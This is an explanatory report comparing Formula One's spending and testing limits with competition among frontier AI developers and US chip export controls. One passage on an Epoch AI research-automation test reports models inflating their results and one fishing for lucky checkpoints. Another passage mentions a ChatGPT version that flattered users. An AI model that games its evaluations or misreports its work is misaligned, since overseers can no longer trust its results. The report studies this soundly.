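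Formula One's head of aerodynamics, Jason Somerville, accepted that teams would not benefit equally from each test. He told the championship's website that a Mercedes wind-tunnel run was arguably more efficient because the team had a strong, well-funded aerodynamics group. He did not expect the scale to make the teams equally competitive within a season, but over a few seasons he thought it "very unlikely you will not see a closing of the grid".

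### How the FIA meters simulation

Teams use computational fluid dynamics, a kind of simulation that calculates how air flows around a digital model of the car. The FIA limits both the number of new shapes a team may simulate and the processing time it may use. It measures processing time in allocation unit hours:

Allocation unit hours = processor cores × seconds × clock speed in GHz / 3,600

The baseline is 6 million units per period. On processors running at 3 GHz, this allows 2 million core-hours, or about 1,490 cores running continuously for eight weeks. The champion could keep about 1,040 cores running, and the tenth-placed team about 1,710.

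The formula counts clock cycles, so a processor that does more in each cycle gives a team more simulation for the same allowance. The FIA limits this advantage by making teams declare their hardware and use only types that every team can obtain. It does not yet let them run these calculations on graphics processors, the chips most AI developers rely on, but plans to allow this from 2028. The limit on processing time applies only to the program that computes the airflow, so preparing a simulation and analysing its results, including with machine learning, do not use up the allowance.

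Teams must report their testing within 14 days of the end of each period and must normally keep the simulated shapes for two years so that inspectors can check them. A team that exceeds a limit loses at least ten times the excess. For example, a team that makes 325 runs when its limit is 320 may make only 270 in the next period.

A team also can't sell its allowance. Only the team that carried out a test may have the data, and tests by a contractor or sister company on a team's behalf count towards that team's limit. Without this ban, Rottenberg's invariance principle suggests that leading teams would buy back the testing they lost under the scale. The ban matters most for Red Bull and Racing Bulls, which have the same owner and started 2026 with 80% and 95% of the baseline. If they could have pooled their results, Red Bull would have had data from two and a half times the champion's allowance.

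### Auditing the teams

The FIA can inspect teams' finances because teams accept its regulations as a condition of entering the championship. Its Cost Cap Administration checks their accounts each year and can open a full investigation (FIA's *Cost Cap Administration*). The heads of the team and of its finance and technical departments must sign a declaration that the accounts are complete and accurate. For the annual accounts, the owner must sign too. Each team must keep five years of records, including staff emails.

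The most obvious way for a team to shift costs is through its sister companies. Some teams belong to groups that also make engines or do engineering work outside Formula One, so an engineer on another company's payroll could solve a problem for the racing team. The regulations require a team to count Formula One work done anywhere in its corporate group. To leave out staff costs as unrelated to Formula One, the team has to prove that they are unrelated.

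Red Bull broke the cap in 2021, the cap's first year. The team reported costs of £114.3 million, £3.7 million under its limit of £118.0 million. The FIA's summary, reprinted in Autosport's *Full FIA report on Red Bull F1 cost cap breach and penalty*, identifies 13 errors that lowered the total by £5.6 million, involving items such as catering, bonuses, travel, unused parts and charges from Red Bull's own engine company. With these corrected, Red Bull had overspent by £1,864,000, or 1.6%. The FIA acknowledged that the excess would have been only £432,652, or 0.37%, if the team had treated a tax credit correctly.

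In October 2022, one day after Red Bull's Max Verstappen won his second drivers' title, the FIA announced that the team had breached the 2021 spending cap (Formula 1). The FIA (2022) said there was no evidence that Red Bull had acted in bad faith or deliberately hidden anything. In a settlement dated 26 October, the team accepted a $7 million fine and a 10% cut in its testing allowance for 12 months. The cut lowered the allowance from 70% of the baseline to 63%, or from 28 wind-tunnel runs a week to about 25. Verstappen kept his 2021 title, which he had won in the final race of that season.

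Violations have since been small. For 2024, the FIA found that nine teams had complied and that Aston Martin had broken a reporting rule but stayed within the cap. *Williams & Alpine hit with FIA penalty* (TheJudge13, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FIA fined Williams and cut its testing for exceeding the 2025 cap by £627,000. Williams's principal, James Vowles, blamed the cost of a corporate restructuring (Stanton, 2026, *Williams' £627,000 F1 Cost Cap Breach*).

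The FIA reached these findings less than a year after each season ended, compared with at least eight years in the Manchester City case. However, the FIA did not accuse Red Bull of concealment, so the Red Bull case does not show how well the audit would detect deliberate deception.

### Results from 2021 to 2026

| Season | Constructors' champion | Runner-up | Margin in points | Drivers' champion |
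|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Mercedes | Red Bull | 28 | Verstappen (Red Bull) |
| 2022 | Red Bull | Ferrari | 205 | Verstappen (Red Bull) |
| 2023 | Red Bull | Mercedes | 451 | Verstappen (Red Bull) |
| 2024 | McLaren | Ferrari | 14 | Verstappen (Red Bull) |
| 2025 | McLaren | Mercedes | 364 | Norris (McLaren) |
| 2026 | Mercedes | Ferrari | 142 when Mercedes secured the title | Antonelli (Mercedes) |

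Red Bull still dominated at first under the new rules. It won 21 of the 22 races in 2023, even though its reduced allowance applied for most of that season, and the runner-up scored less than half as many points. In 2024, McLaren and Ferrari fought for the title until the last race, and Red Bull came third. McLaren then won the title easily in 2025, with 14 victories in 24 races.

The constructors' title has changed hands more often than before. Three teams have won it in the six seasons since the rules began. Mercedes won its eighth in a row in 2021, and no team has won more than two in a row since. But the same few teams remain in front. Red Bull, McLaren, Ferrari and Mercedes won every race from 2022 to 2025, and Aston Martin finished seventh in 2025. In 2020 Andrew Green, technical director of the team that became Aston Martin, had called the big teams "dinosaurs" that would have to shrink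 (*This is how F1's new sliding scale aero development rules work*).

The field did get closer. In 2025 the slowest team, Alpine, was on average only 1.369% slower than the fastest car over a single lap, the smallest gap this century, according to The Race. On a 90-second lap, that is about 1.2 seconds. McLaren could still win the title by 364 points because points depend on finishing order, and a car that is slightly but consistently faster can win most of the races.

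McLaren's rise is the best example of how the scale might help a team catch up. It finished fifth in 2022, so it began 2023 with 90% of the baseline, or 43% more testing than Red Bull had after its penalty. It won the championship in 2024. But McLaren had also opened a new wind tunnel in 2023, and Red Bull's star designer, Adrian Newey, announced in 2024 that he would leave. The scale did not stop McLaren from increasing its winning margin in 2025, when it had the smallest testing allowance of any team.

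The cost cap may also make it harder to catch up during a season. Motorsport Week (2026) attributes Red Bull's fall in 2024 partly to the cap limiting how quickly the team could respond. Before 2021, a rich team that started the year with a poor car could pay for rapid improvements. *Is the budget cap really making F1 2025 worse?* (The Race, 2025) gives the example of 2008, when McLaren and Ferrari kept upgrading their cars throughout a close title fight. But BMW Sauber stopped developing its car that year while it still had a chance at the title, so teams could give up on a season even without a cap.

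### The allowance or the design rules?

The FIA introduced new rules on car design in 2022, one year after the cap and the sliding scale. The Race credits the closer field partly to these rules, which left teams less freedom and required more standard or shared parts. The design rules then stayed much the same until 2025. Teams tend to converge under stable rules even without a cap or sliding scale, because they can copy the best ideas and the leader finds it harder to keep improving.

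*The Impact of FIA's 2022 Rule Changes on Competitive Balance*, a thesis by Prince, compared race lap times in 2021 and 2022 after adjusting for the driver, track and lap. The standard deviation fell by 8.8% and the Gini coefficient by 6.8%, but there was no significant change among the fastest fifth of laps. The cap and the scale applied in both seasons, which suggests the design rules were responsible. However, the scale also became much steeper in 2022, so it may have contributed.

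Foghsgaard and Nymand (2024), in *The Impact of Financial Regulations on Competitive Balance*, analysed every race from 1998 to 2023 and found no evidence that the cap had improved balance within races, within seasons or from one season to the next. They warn that the 2022 design rules obscure the cap's effect. Their data end with Red Bull's most dominant season and so exclude the close contest of 2024.

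*Ranking-based competitive balance measures in Formula One* (Petróczy and Csató, 2026) compares the starting and finishing order in all 1,125 races from 1950 to 2024. It counts balance as better when drivers change places more. By this measure, balance has been worse in the last two decades than ever before, partly because cars break down less often, which has made races more predictable.

Petróczy and Csató also tested for lasting shifts in balance and found three, the latest in the early 1990s. Their main test could not have detected an effect of the cap, because it required each phase to cover at least 15% of the 75 seasons and the cap had been in force for only four. A version that allowed much shorter phases also found no shift after 1990. The measure is weak evidence about parity between teams because it tracks how drivers change places, not which team has the best car.

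The 2026 season was a partial test, because the FIA replaced the design rules for both cars and engines but left the testing scale unchanged. Mercedes moved from a distant second to champion, and led Ferrari by 142 points when it secured the title in São Paulo (Wong, *F1 Team Principals congraulate Mercedes on 2026 Constructors' Championship win*, 2026). Ferrari, McLaren, Red Bull and Racing Bulls took the next four places (El Destape, *Así quedó la Copa de Constructores de la Fórmula 1*, 2026).

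The sliding scale may have helped Mercedes a little. Teams could not start wind-tunnel work on their 2026 cars until January 2025, when Mercedes had 85% of the baseline allowance and McLaren had 70%. But the teams with the largest allowances did not challenge for the title. The scale also does not cover engines, for which the FIA has a separate waiver, known as ADUO, that gives manufacturers that have fallen behind more scope for development. Ruberti and Mecaj (2026) compare Mercedes's strong start with its dominance after the last major engine change, in 2014. But the engine cannot be the whole explanation, because McLaren used the same one and finished behind Mercedes.

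New design rules have often brought a new champion, with or without limits on resources. Formula One made major changes to its cars in 2009, 2014, 2017, 2022 and 2026, and the constructors' title changed hands in each of those seasons except 2017. In the other seasons since 2009, the title changed hands in one of the nine before the spending cap and the testing scale, and in one of the four under them. That is consistent with the limits helping, but the difference rests on a single title, McLaren's in 2024.

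## Frontier AI in 2026: close rivals without balance rules

The leading American AI developers have stayed close to one another without a spending cap, a draft, a testing limit or a league that redistributes their revenue. Because they are already fairly even, a parity rule would mainly need to stop one developer from pulling away.

### Shares of compute

At the end of 2025, no developer had as much as a third of the combined compute used by the five largest. The figures below come from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. They cover computing power for research, training and serving customers, measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.

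| Developer | Median estimate (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19% |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10% |

The Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares, is:

H = 0.284² + 0.258² + 0.194² + 0.163² + 0.100² ≈ 0.222

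Five equal shares would give 0.200. On a scale from 0 for equal shares to 1 for a single owner, the five developers score 0.03. OpenAI had 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI. That ratio is smaller than the one in Formula One before the cost cap, when Mercedes spent 3.4 times as much as Williams.

The ranges are too wide to say which developer was first. OpenAI has disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converts this into chips using Nvidia's sales. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a leaked OpenAI memo, which put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts, as the main evidence for that company. For Google DeepMind and Meta, it is hard to work out how much of the parent company's computing power goes to its AI lab. But only large errors would change the overall picture. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind were both at the top of their ranges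 and the other three at the bottom, the index would still be only 0.28.

These totals include compute used to serve customers, which does not directly improve the next model. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and the other half to serve customers. Anthropic spent more than half of its compute budget on research and training, so the two companies were probably closer in research compute than in total compute.

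The order is also changing quickly. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and finds that this spending is growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. If their computing power grew at the same rates, Anthropic would catch up with OpenAI about 16 months after the end of 2025. Nothing would stop the trend at that point, and two years later Anthropic would have almost 1.8 times as much compute as OpenAI.

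### Who is in front

Several companies have held first place, and which one leads at any moment depends on the test. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) lists four that could plausibly have claimed to have the world's best model at some point in the previous two to three years: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI.

| Period | Measure | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to 2025 | Length of task that a model can complete half the time | OpenAI (best result of each year) |
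| Early 2026 | The same measure | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.6) |
| Late October 2026 | Epoch AI's own office tasks | Anthropic and OpenAI, tied at 65% |
| Late October 2026 | Artificial Analysis's index of benchmarks | Google (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| November 2026 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Anthropic and OpenAI, the top two |

The first measure comes from the evaluation group METR. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) lists METR's best result for each year, which rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. An OpenAI model had the best result every year from 2022 to 2025, but the list does not show whether the lead changed hands within a year.

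By autumn 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google shared the top places. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did about equally well on Epoch's everyday work. Three days later, in *AI #192*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported that Google had announced a model that led the Artificial Analysis index, although nobody outside the company could use it yet. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) names those two models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, as the leaders on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single scale.

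Small differences on these indexes mean little. In the data behind Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 in November 2025, with an uncertainty range of about seven points. Anthropic has estimated that its best models improved by 13.6 points a year on its own version of the index, according to a statement quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Over eight months of progress in two*. At that rate, seven points is about six months of progress, so one developer could be months ahead of another without a clear difference in their scores.

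Public rankings also leave out unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on charts that Anthropic released in December, points to three such models from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2. OpenAI also had an unreleased model in November, but without scores for both models on the same test, outsiders can't tell whether the private gap is wider or narrower than the public one.

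Compute alone does not determine who leads. Meta had about 60% more compute than SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, but Goldstein and Salib's list includes SpaceXAI's predecessor and not Meta. This may be partly because Meta moved many of its chips to frontier AI only late that year.

### What keeps the leaders close

Extra compute brings diminishing returns. Goldstein and Salib explain that capability follows a power law, so doubling a model's performance takes many times more training compute. If ten times the compute cut a model's error rate by 10%, OpenAI's 46% advantage in total compute over Anthropic would cut the error rate by only about 1.7%. Even OpenAI's advantage over SpaceXAI would cut it by less than 5%.

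The cost of reaching any level of capability also falls fast. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $350 million in a year and $125 million in two. Their main example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which in late 2024 reported spending just over $5 million to train a model better than GPT-4, which had cost OpenAI more than $100 million. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the research that made the training cheap, but a company that copies the method does not have to pay for that research.

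Ideas spread between companies. Google's researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, when Google had far more money and computing power than any AI start-up. OpenAI and Anthropic then used the design to overtake Google. But some ideas are less useful to small developers. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a technique that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. Such a technique would help the five largest developers stay level with one another while leaving smaller ones further behind.

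A developer can also rent its hardware, so one that is gaining customers does not have to build its own data centres. Cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. At the end of 2025, the five developers together probably used less than half of the world's working AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so there was plenty of computing power to bid for.

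### Is AI a natural monopoly?

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. If C(Q) is the cost of supplying a quantity Q, the condition is:

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Railways are the standard example of a natural monopoly, because a second track costs as much as the first and may carry no extra passengers. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI has the same structure. Training a model is expensive and answering one more question is cheap, so the average cost keeps falling as the number of users grows. They also argue that the developer of a popular model collects more data from users, which improves the model and attracts more users. Their proposed remedies include regulating AI companies like utilities, financing competitors and creating a public alternative.

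Goldstein and Salib reply that training costs are small compared with the market. In their illustration, a company spends $1 billion on training and $5 billion on serving customers, and takes in more than $10 billion. Two companies splitting the same customers would spend $7 billion in total, 17% more than the $6 billion one company would spend. These figures still meet the strict definition of a natural monopoly, so their argument is really that the market's revenue can cover the duplicated training costs.

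The illustration also understates the fixed cost, because developers spend far more on experiments than on the final training run. OpenAI spent a reported $16.3 billion on compute in 2025, and roughly half of its computing power went to research and training. If that means $8 billion for research and training and $8 billion for everything else, one company would need $16 billion. Two companies that each did the research and training but split the rest would need $24 billion, or 50% more. A follower can avoid some of this cost by copying, so the spread of ideas matters more to the argument than the price of a training run.

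Goldstein and Salib's answer on user data is stronger. Developers now improve their models largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and its developer rewards the successful attempts. This depends more on well-designed problems than on having many users. Too much training on users' reactions can make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of ChatGPT began flattering people. Customers also have different preferences, and some pay for more than one model.

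The economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra accept that competition is fierce but expect pressure towards concentration. INET's *Neural Network Effects*, a summary of their work, reports that 14 companies had surpassed the original GPT-4 by October 2024 and that they charged barely enough to cover the cost of running their models. But it also lists advantages for early leaders. They have already secured scarce chips, data and researchers, their customers may not bother to switch, and partnerships with cloud companies could shut rivals out. A leader might also use its AI to develop the next generation faster, which Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop.

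Goldstein and Salib point out that this analysis came before DeepSeek's success and the shift to reinforcement learning. Those events weaken the arguments about data and training costs, but not the one about feedback.

The two sides are also partly discussing different things. Companies six months behind the frontier can keep prices low, which is what Goldstein and Salib mainly want to show. If the same developer stayed six months ahead for ten years, consumers might do well, but that developer would still have lasting dominance. Goldstein and Salib's argument against monopoly therefore gives only partial support for expecting parity.

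### Who owns the chips and who can pay for them

Renting computing power keeps the market open only while the owners are willing to rent it out. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google and Meta also develop frontier models. Google supplies chips to Anthropic while competing with it, and could keep more of them for itself if it valued a lead in AI more than the rental income.

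Each step back along the supply chain tends to have fewer companies. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculated a Herfindahl index for each step, which measures market concentration on a scale up to 10,000. Model use scores about 1,150 and cloud computing 1,410, both below the level that American authorities call highly concentrated. Advanced chip packaging scores 8,100, and the machines that print the most advanced chips score 10,000 because a single company makes them. At present, competition among five owners to rent computing power to developers is a reasonable safeguard for those developers, but a supplier with no competitor could decide which of them grew.

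Revenue is the second threat to parity, because successful developers can spend it on more compute. Todd (2026) writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that this "keeps the flywheel going". Prize money likewise helps successful clubs keep winning in European football.

So far this effect has mostly helped a company that was behind. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue tripled in a year, from $13 billion to more than $40 billion in August 2026. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in three months. Anthropic used part of the money to catch up in compute. Investors also cover these companies' large losses, so a developer can expand before its revenue does. UEFA's break-even rule was meant to stop football clubs from doing this.

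The more likely danger may be a contest between only two developers. In an example from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's AI computing power. If their computing power quadruples each year while the world's total triples, they would have 40% in about two and a half years and around 80% in five. The two companies could be at parity with each other while everyone else ran short of chips.

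### AI that speeds up its owner's research

The third threat is the feedback loop, and METR has measured a small part of it. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to work with Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Each participant had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

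Suppose that one developer has the better model, its rival has only the older one, and work of this kind takes up half of their research time. If nothing else gets faster, a year's research takes the first developer:

0.5 + 0.5 / 1.8 ≈ 0.78 years

The developer with the better model therefore works about 1.29 times as fast as its rival and gains nearly three and a half months on it each year. That advantage disappears if the rival can use that model too, so a developer gains most from models it doesn't release.

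Whether the lead keeps growing depends on how quickly the follower copies. Let f be the extra progress that each point of lead brings in a year, and c the share of the lead that the follower removes each year by copying. Then:

Lead next year = lead this year × (1 + f − c)

With f at 0.5, a lead of 3 points grows to 6.2 points after four years if the follower can copy away 30% of the lead each year (c = 0.3), but shrinks to 1.2 points if it can copy away 70% (c = 0.7). A developer that hides its methods lowers c, while a balance mechanism would have to raise c or lower f.

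AI is still a poor replacement for human researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that asked two models to invent a better way to improve a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. The target was SDPO, a recent method devised by people that neither model had seen.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's improvement after the researchers allowed for its slower training and removed gains that came from repeating nearly identical runs. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models inflated their results, and Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

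Two newer models fell short of the original result even though the SDPO paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly rebuilding the known method, without citing its source. So part of the difficulty is carrying out an idea, as well as having it.

This was a single task, and Owen and Bye expect later models to do better. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies, and warns that most tests cover narrow problems with easily checked answers. But a developer does not need full automation to benefit from feedback. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's researchers were roughly doubling their use of coding agents every month in autumn 2026. The estimate doesn't measure how much faster they work, so the size of f remains unknown.

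### Better algorithms or more compute?

In December 2026, Anthropic published evidence that better methods account for much of the recent progress. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, released the company's record of pretraining loss in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training, so lower is better. Kaplan was replying to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had released OpenAI's record two weeks earlier.

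Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Kaplan attributes this to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). A commenter in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the statement covers only most of the models, so the largest may have needed more.

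A run of 10²⁶ operations is small compared with Anthropic's resources. All the chips the company had at the end of 2025, running at 40% of their maximum speed, could have completed one in about 30 hours. Most of a developer's compute must therefore go to experiments, other training and serving customers.

Kaplan's figures also show how much the later stages of training can add. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the ECI. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports a larger gain at OpenAI, where GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly equal losses but scored 127, 142.5 and 149.

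*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. The models' measured capabilities have not accelerated as much, and researchers disagree about why.

The importance of algorithms could help parity, because copying an idea costs less than buying a million chips, or harm it, because a company can keep an idea secret. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He says compute remains an important basis for AI research. Algorithms and compute reinforce each other, since a company with better methods still needs chips to test its next ideas.

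### How the industry differs from a league

Five differences matter for anyone who wants to borrow a league's rules:

- **Nothing resets.** Every team starts a new season with no points. An AI developer starts each generation with the models, chips, customers and secrets it already has, so an early advantage can compound.
- **Anyone may enter.** A league decides who can join. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all began as newcomers to a field where Google was already strong, and a rule that bound only today's five leaders would leave out the next one.
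- **Nobody governs the contest.** Formula One teams must report their processor time. To estimate Anthropic's compute, Epoch AI had to rely on a competitor's leaked memo.
- **Rivals can do without one another.** An AI developer could still sell its product if every competitor closed.
- **Companies trade the main input.** A Formula One team may not sell its testing allowance. AI developers can rent computing power to each other, and they do.

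SpaceX rents computing power to two of its competitors, Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI reports that the agreement with Anthropic covers all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of a second site. Anthropic pays up to $15 billion a year, more than twice what it spent on all its compute in 2025.

If Colossus 1 is moved from SpaceXAI to Anthropic in the end-of-2025 figures and nothing else changes, the Herfindahl index rises from 0.222 to 0.236. Compute becomes less equal across the five developers, although Anthropic goes from 68% of OpenAI's compute to 85%. SpaceX is expanding the second site, so it has not necessarily stopped competing.

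Rottenberg's invariance principle predicts this. SpaceX owned the chips, but Anthropic had more demand for them and was willing to pay. If a government gave extra chips to developers that had fallen behind, some of them might likewise sell or rent the chips to the leaders unless the government banned it.

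## Chip export controls: rationing compute to keep a lead

Since 2022, the United States has tried to keep China behind in AI by using export controls to limit the advanced chips that Chinese companies can buy. These controls work like Formula One's sliding scale in reverse, because the competitor that is already behind gets less. No government has yet rationed compute to make AI developers more equal. The export controls are the only large real-world test of whether changing who gets compute changes who has the best models.

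### The rules since 2022

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls. It imposed the first broad limits on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment on 7 October 2022 (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). BIS tightened them a year later, and in November 2023 it began to require a licence for selling advanced chips to any company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever the buyer was (Greenberg Traurig, a law firm). It tightened the controls again in December 2024.

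In January 2025 the Biden administration went much further and capped exports of compute to most of the world, according to *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), a report by the think tank CNAS. Four months later the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the cap, known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Quartz (2026) reports that some Chinese companies may then have bought Nvidia's best chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance that the 2023 licence requirement still applied to such purchases.

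One change relaxed the controls. Since January 2026, BIS has considered applications to sell China chips of the class of Nvidia's H200, a less advanced product, case by case. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) cap total shipments of a chip to China at 50% of shipments of the same chip to American customers. This cap is the part of the controls most like a sporting allotment, since it ties the follower's ration to the leader's own use. But the ration would stop growing once American customers moved on to newer chips.

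### The rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips that it could not buy. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the cloud was not an export. The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, narrows that exception.

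A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips anywhere if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million, at one data centre or across several linked ones. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100's is about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s.

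That is very little by frontier AI standards. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 30 hours on all of Anthropic's chips, but about five years on 760 H100s.

The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The US government thinks chips are especially likely to reach China from these countries. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

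Several gaps remain. A Chinese company can still rent smaller amounts of compute from unlinked data centres, although it would need about 130 of them to assemble 100,000 H100s. Online shops and social media companies may keep using chips for recommendation systems, and the same chips could train a language model if nobody checked. The licence requirement also depends on what the supplier knows, which gives customers a reason to hide behind intermediaries. The rule also does nothing about chips that smugglers have already brought into China.

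### The gap in compute

Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Its figures imply that China had around 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, not counting any that Chinese companies rented abroad. OpenAI alone was using about 1.7 million.

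Chinese companies' lower revenue also contributes to this gap. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Without export controls they would surely buy more American chips, but they could not afford to match their American rivals' purchases. Comparing the two countries therefore overstates the effect of the controls.

### The gap in months

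Every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

The most detailed recent estimate of the gap between Chinese and American models concerns Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot announced in July 2026. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), measures the gap in two directions. The backward-looking gap is how long ago American models reached the level of today's best Chinese model. The forward-looking gap, which requires a forecast, is how long Chinese models will take to reach today's American frontier.

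| Measure, July 2026 | Gap in months |
|---|---|
| ECI, backward-looking, Kimi K3 against the nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| ECI, backward-looking, from each country's trend | 6.1 |
| Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 against the nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| Artificial Analysis index, from each country's trend | 2.9 |
| ECI, forward-looking, for Moonshot or its rival Z.AI to match Claude Mythos Preview | 8.6 to 8.8 |
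| ECI, forward-looking, from China's overall trend | 11 |

The two indexes disagree partly because they test different things. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is strong at coding. On FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, it still trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The ECI draws on a wider range of tests and adjusts for their difficulty, so it is the better guide to general ability, but it is imprecise. The 90% range for Kimi K3's preliminary score was more than four points wide, equivalent to nearly four months of progress at the frontier's recent pace.

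Percentage gaps can make the lead look smaller than it is. Stanford's 2026 AI Index concluded that the gap had "effectively closed" because the top American model led by only 2.7% in March, according to Business Today (2026). Claude Fable 5's lead over Kimi K3 on the ECI was also just under 3%, which corresponded to a gap of almost four months.

A lag of the same number of months also means a larger capability gap than it used to. Epoch AI finds that models that reason before answering have improved by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models that do not. A seven-month lag equals 3.5 points at the slower rate and about 8 at the faster one.

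These measures do not show what the gap would have been without controls. The ECI comparison starts after the first controls began, and there is no similar country that was not subject to them to use as a comparison. European football's spending rules are hard to judge for the same reason.

### What a sevenfold gap in compute is worth

A rough calculation shows how large a lag to expect from compute alone. Suppose that capability depends only on effective compute, meaning the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, and that both countries use the same methods. If the leader has R times as much compute as the follower, compute grows by a factor g each year and efficiency by a factor a, then:

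Lag in years = ln(R) / ln(g × a)

The American share of compute is 7.2 times China's. If compute triples each year in both countries and efficiency doubles every eight months (about 2.8-fold a year), China's expected lag is about 11 months. If efficiency instead improves sixfold a year, the lag falls to about eight months.

The measured gap is usually somewhat smaller than this, which fits the view that Chinese developers have found ways around the controls. It could also mean that the method is too crude, since national totals include compute used to serve customers, and the compute that each country's best developer can use for research matters most.

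The formula also shows why rationing compute has a limited effect while progress is fast. If the American advantage stays the same, so does the lag, and raising the advantage from 7.2 times to 11 times would add only about two and a half months.

### What Chinese companies report

The companies themselves say they are short of compute. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the effect of access to restricted American chips "huge, really huge". Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents the chips it trains on and prefers overseas providers (Faisal 2026, *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*).

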